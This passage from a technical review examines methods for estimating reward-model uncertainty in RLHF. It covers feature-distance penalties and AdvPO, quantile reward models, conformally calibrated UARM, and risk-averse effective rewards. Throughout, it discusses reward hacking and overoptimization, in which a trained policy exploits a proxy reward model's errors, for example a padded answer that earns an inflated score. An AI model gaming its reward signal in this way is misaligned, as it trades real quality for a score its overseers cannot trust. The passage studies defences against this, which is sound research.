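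Suppose there are two features, c is 1, and all 99 training answers have the features (1, 0). M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another answer with the features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. An answer with (10, 0) also has an uncertainty of b, because its first feature is ten times larger than in any training answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the score's error is probably at most U plus a constant. However, M sums over individual answers, while preference data determine only the differences between scores. If both answers in every pair open with a greeting, greetings count as well covered in M, even though the comparisons give no information about a greeting's value. The measure also fails if the network gives a bad answer nearly the same features as a good one, as the image classifier did with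 dogs and cats.

To check the measure, the researchers trained a language model with PPO and no KL penalty, using a 7-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. They scored its answers every ten steps. U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened, both for assistant answers and for Reddit summaries. On the summaries, disagreement among three smaller reward models did not rise steadily with the gap, and neither did disagreement among five. The uncertainty estimate from a Gaussian process, another distance-based method, rose between steps 100 and 500 on the summaries, when the two scores were still close.

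These results appear as graphs without correlation coefficients. The gap and the uncertainty both grow during training, so almost anything else that grows, such as the KL divergence or answer length, might track the gap. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether U tracks it better than these do.

They then used U in two ways. One version subtracts a penalty from each answer's score. The other, AdvPO, applies the penalty to the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of a set of reference answers. If half the policy's answers have the features (1, 1), half have (1, −1) and the reference answers have (1, 0), AdvPO applies no penalty because both averages are (1, 0). An error in the second feature's weight would raise one half's scores and lower the other's by the same amount.

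GPT-4 compared each pair of resulting answers twice, once in each order, and people decided the unclear cases. With human preference data, the per-answer penalty beat plain PPO by 67 wins to 54 on 200 assistant prompts, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 50 to 30 on 100 posts to summarize. AdvPO beat plain PPO by 62 to 40 on the assistant prompts and by 75 to 18 on the posts.

Much of AdvPO's advantage on the summaries came from the reference answers. Its lead narrowed to 55 to 39 against a version of PPO that also used them. The researchers also used different criteria to choose the final PPO and AdvPO models. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which favours overoptimized models if that reward comes from the proxy. For AdvPO, they looked for a checkpoint where the reward was high and uncertainty was not still rising. Some of AdvPO's improvement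 may therefore come from stopping at a better time.

### Predicting quantiles of the reward

A reward model can also predict a distribution directly. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained small output layers on a frozen 8-billion-parameter model to predict 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness. A second network weights the attributes according to the prompt. Dorka then trained a language model to maximize

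E[−exp(−a · r)]

where E is the average over the predicted rewards r, and a sets how much low rewards matter. With a = 2, an answer certain to get 0.5 has a utility of −0.37, while one equally likely to get 0 or 1 has a utility of −0.57.

The reward model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, compared with 90.8 for a similar model without quantiles. The trained language model had higher low-end reward quantiles than one trained on the average reward, and about the same average reward. But these quantiles and averages came from the same reward model, so they would look good even if its quantiles were wrong.

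Dorka's quantiles describe aleatoric uncertainty, mainly disagreement among people. A wide distribution can mean that an answer is controversial, and an unfamiliar answer can still get a narrow distribution. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes other designs that use probabilistic outputs and ensembles to model both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

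### Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, combine predicted quantiles with conformal calibration. Their method, UARM, uses the median as the reward and learns each quantile by minimizing the pinball loss:

loss = τ · max(0, u) + (1 − τ) · max(0, −u)

Here u is the actual rating minus the prediction, and τ is the quantile's level. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 when the prediction is 1 point too low and 0.1 when it is 1 point too high. The average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction.

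The quantiles divide the possible ratings into bins that should be equally likely. For each answer in a held-out calibration set, UARM tries the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest run of two neighbouring bins, and so on, and records how many bins it needs to include the actual rating. With ten bins, 99 calibration answers and a target of 90% coverage, it uses the 90th smallest count. If that count is eight, the interval for any new answer is its narrowest run of eight bins, which may span 1 point for a routine answer and 6 for an unusual one.

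The interval's width changes how strongly the answer affects training. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each an advantage, its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with positive advantages become more likely. UARM converts the width into a noise variance and replaces the advantage with

S / (S + noise variance) · (score − mean) / √S

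S is the group's variance minus the average noise variance, with a floor just above zero. In an example from the paper, a good answer scores 8 and a padded one 20, while the group's mean is 9. Standard GRPO gives them advantages of −0.15 and 1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three, UARM cuts the padded answer's advantage to about 0.40 but also lowers the good answer's to −0.22. The mean still includes the inflated score, so the good answer remains below average and training makes it less likely.

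One very uncertain answer can also shrink the advantages of the whole group. If the padded answer's noise had a standard deviation of 14, the average noise variance would exceed the group's variance, S would drop to its floor, and all four advantages would be close to zero. The conversion from interval width to noise makes this more likely because it divides the full width by 1.645. For a normal distribution, it should divide the half-width, so the noise variance comes out four times too large.

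Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets of rated answers. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty and measured the average absolute error on that half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty (random half) | 0.595 | 0.832 | 0.206 |
| Ensemble | 0.509 | 0.507 | 0.167 |
| Best competing method | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.052 |
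| UARM | 0.423 | 0.461 | 0.016 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three. This metric rewards accurate predictions as well as accurate uncertainty, so predicting every rating better would also lower the error. The test answers came from the same datasets as the training and calibration answers. According to the paper's abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the main experiments involve no language-model training. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of these effects to future work, and acknowledge that severe distribution shift during training may make the intervals less reliable.

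### How optimization breaks a 90% interval

Conformal calibration guarantees 90% coverage only for new answers that are exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee is also an average, so coverage could be 95% for nine-tenths of the answers and 45% for the remaining tenth, which optimization may favour. UARM's stronger theorem, about coverage for each individual answer, assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones as data accumulate.

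Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. An interval extending 1.645 points either side of the score covers the true quality of 90% of answers. With the same reward model and source of answers, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a score about 1.8 points too high on average, and the interval covers its true quality only about 44% of the time.

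Training can also move the policy to answers on which the reward model makes larger errors. If the reward model overrates the new answers by 3 points on average, with the same spread of errors, coverage falls to 9%. Doubling the interval's width for these answers would raise coverage to only 61%.

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.3, coverage of 90% can fall no lower than 60%. Choosing the best of 100 distinct answers produces a distance of about 0.95, so the bound allows coverage to fall to zero.

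Conformal methods can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration answers that the new policy is likely to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the density ratios needed for this are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. Even with exact ratios, a few answers can get most of the weight. If the new policy picks the best of 100 answers, 1,000 calibration answers would provide only about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones.

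Fresh calibration data work better. Fayyazi and colleagues measured coverage while language models trained on mathematics, science and programming problems. They used conformal thresholds to decide how many attempts each problem needed, and recalibrated the thresholds every 50 steps with new attempts from the current policy. At the checkpoints, coverage fell at most 0.2 percentage points below its target, but it may have fallen further between them. Recalibration also depended on an automatic checker to mark the new attempts, whereas a reward model trained on human preferences would need new human ratings each time.

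Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, include the shift in the guarantee itself. They use recent training data to set limits on policy updates, and bound the share of new values outside the limits by

α + 2ε + 2D

α is the target share, ε is the sampling discrepancy, and D is the drift since the data were collected. If α is 10%, ε is 1% and D is 5%, the bound is 22%. Neither study measured the coverage of a reward model's intervals while a policy trained against the model.

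### An effective reward from a distribution

If a reward model supplies a distribution, training still needs a single number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by imagining an adversary that can shift the distribution towards lower rewards. Shifting it costs the adversary λ times the KL divergence between the new and old distributions. The worst result for the answer is

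effective reward = −λ · log E[exp(−r / λ)]

The researchers set λ equal to the weight on the KL penalty in the language model's training, though they note that the two can differ. With a = 1/λ, the formula ranks answers exactly as Dorka's utility does. If the distribution is normal, it simplifies to

mean − variance / (2λ)

This is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used with ensembles, except that the KL weight λ now determines its strength. A KL weight of 0.2 multiplies the variance by 2.5, and a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 50. A developer who weakens the KL penalty should therefore strengthen the variance penalty. The effective reward approaches the mean as λ grows and the lowest possible reward as λ shrinks.

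The simplified formula can be very inaccurate when λ is small. Suppose an answer's reward is 4 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 3.2 and its variance is 2.56.

| λ | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance / (2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −9.6 |

The last value is far below the worst possible reward, so the penalty would reject answers by scoring them lower than even an adversary could. Variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five members, the typical relative error is about 71%.

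Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite rule. If training treats a high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal and averages over the uncertainty, the effective reward for a normal distribution is the mean plus variance / (2λ). The mathematics alone therefore does not justify subtracting the variance. The reason to subtract it is that optimization selects for overrated answers, and subtraction helps only if the distribution is wide for those answers.

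### Missing tests and baselines

Although most of these methods are meant to handle unfamiliar answers, none of the studies measured how well its uncertainty estimate detected them.

| Method | Correlation with error | OOD detection | Better final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | Not tested | Not tested | Higher gold score with best-of-n |
| Feature distance | Rose with the proxy–gold gap, in graphs | Not tested | Higher win rates |
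| Dorka's quantiles | Not tested | Not tested | Judged only by its own quantiles |
| UARM | Lower error in the most certain half | Not tested | Not tested |
| Effective reward | Theory only | Theory only | Theory only |

The policy results also lack simple comparisons. The Laplace approximation was not compared with drawing fewer answers and stopping before the gold score falls. Zhang and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.05 in their main comparison and reported no run with a length penalty or a stronger KL penalty, such as the weight of 0.2 that stopped the gold score from falling for Coste and colleagues. Dorka's reward model corrected for verbosity in both policies, so comparing them does not show whether that correction alone would have prevented the worst answers.
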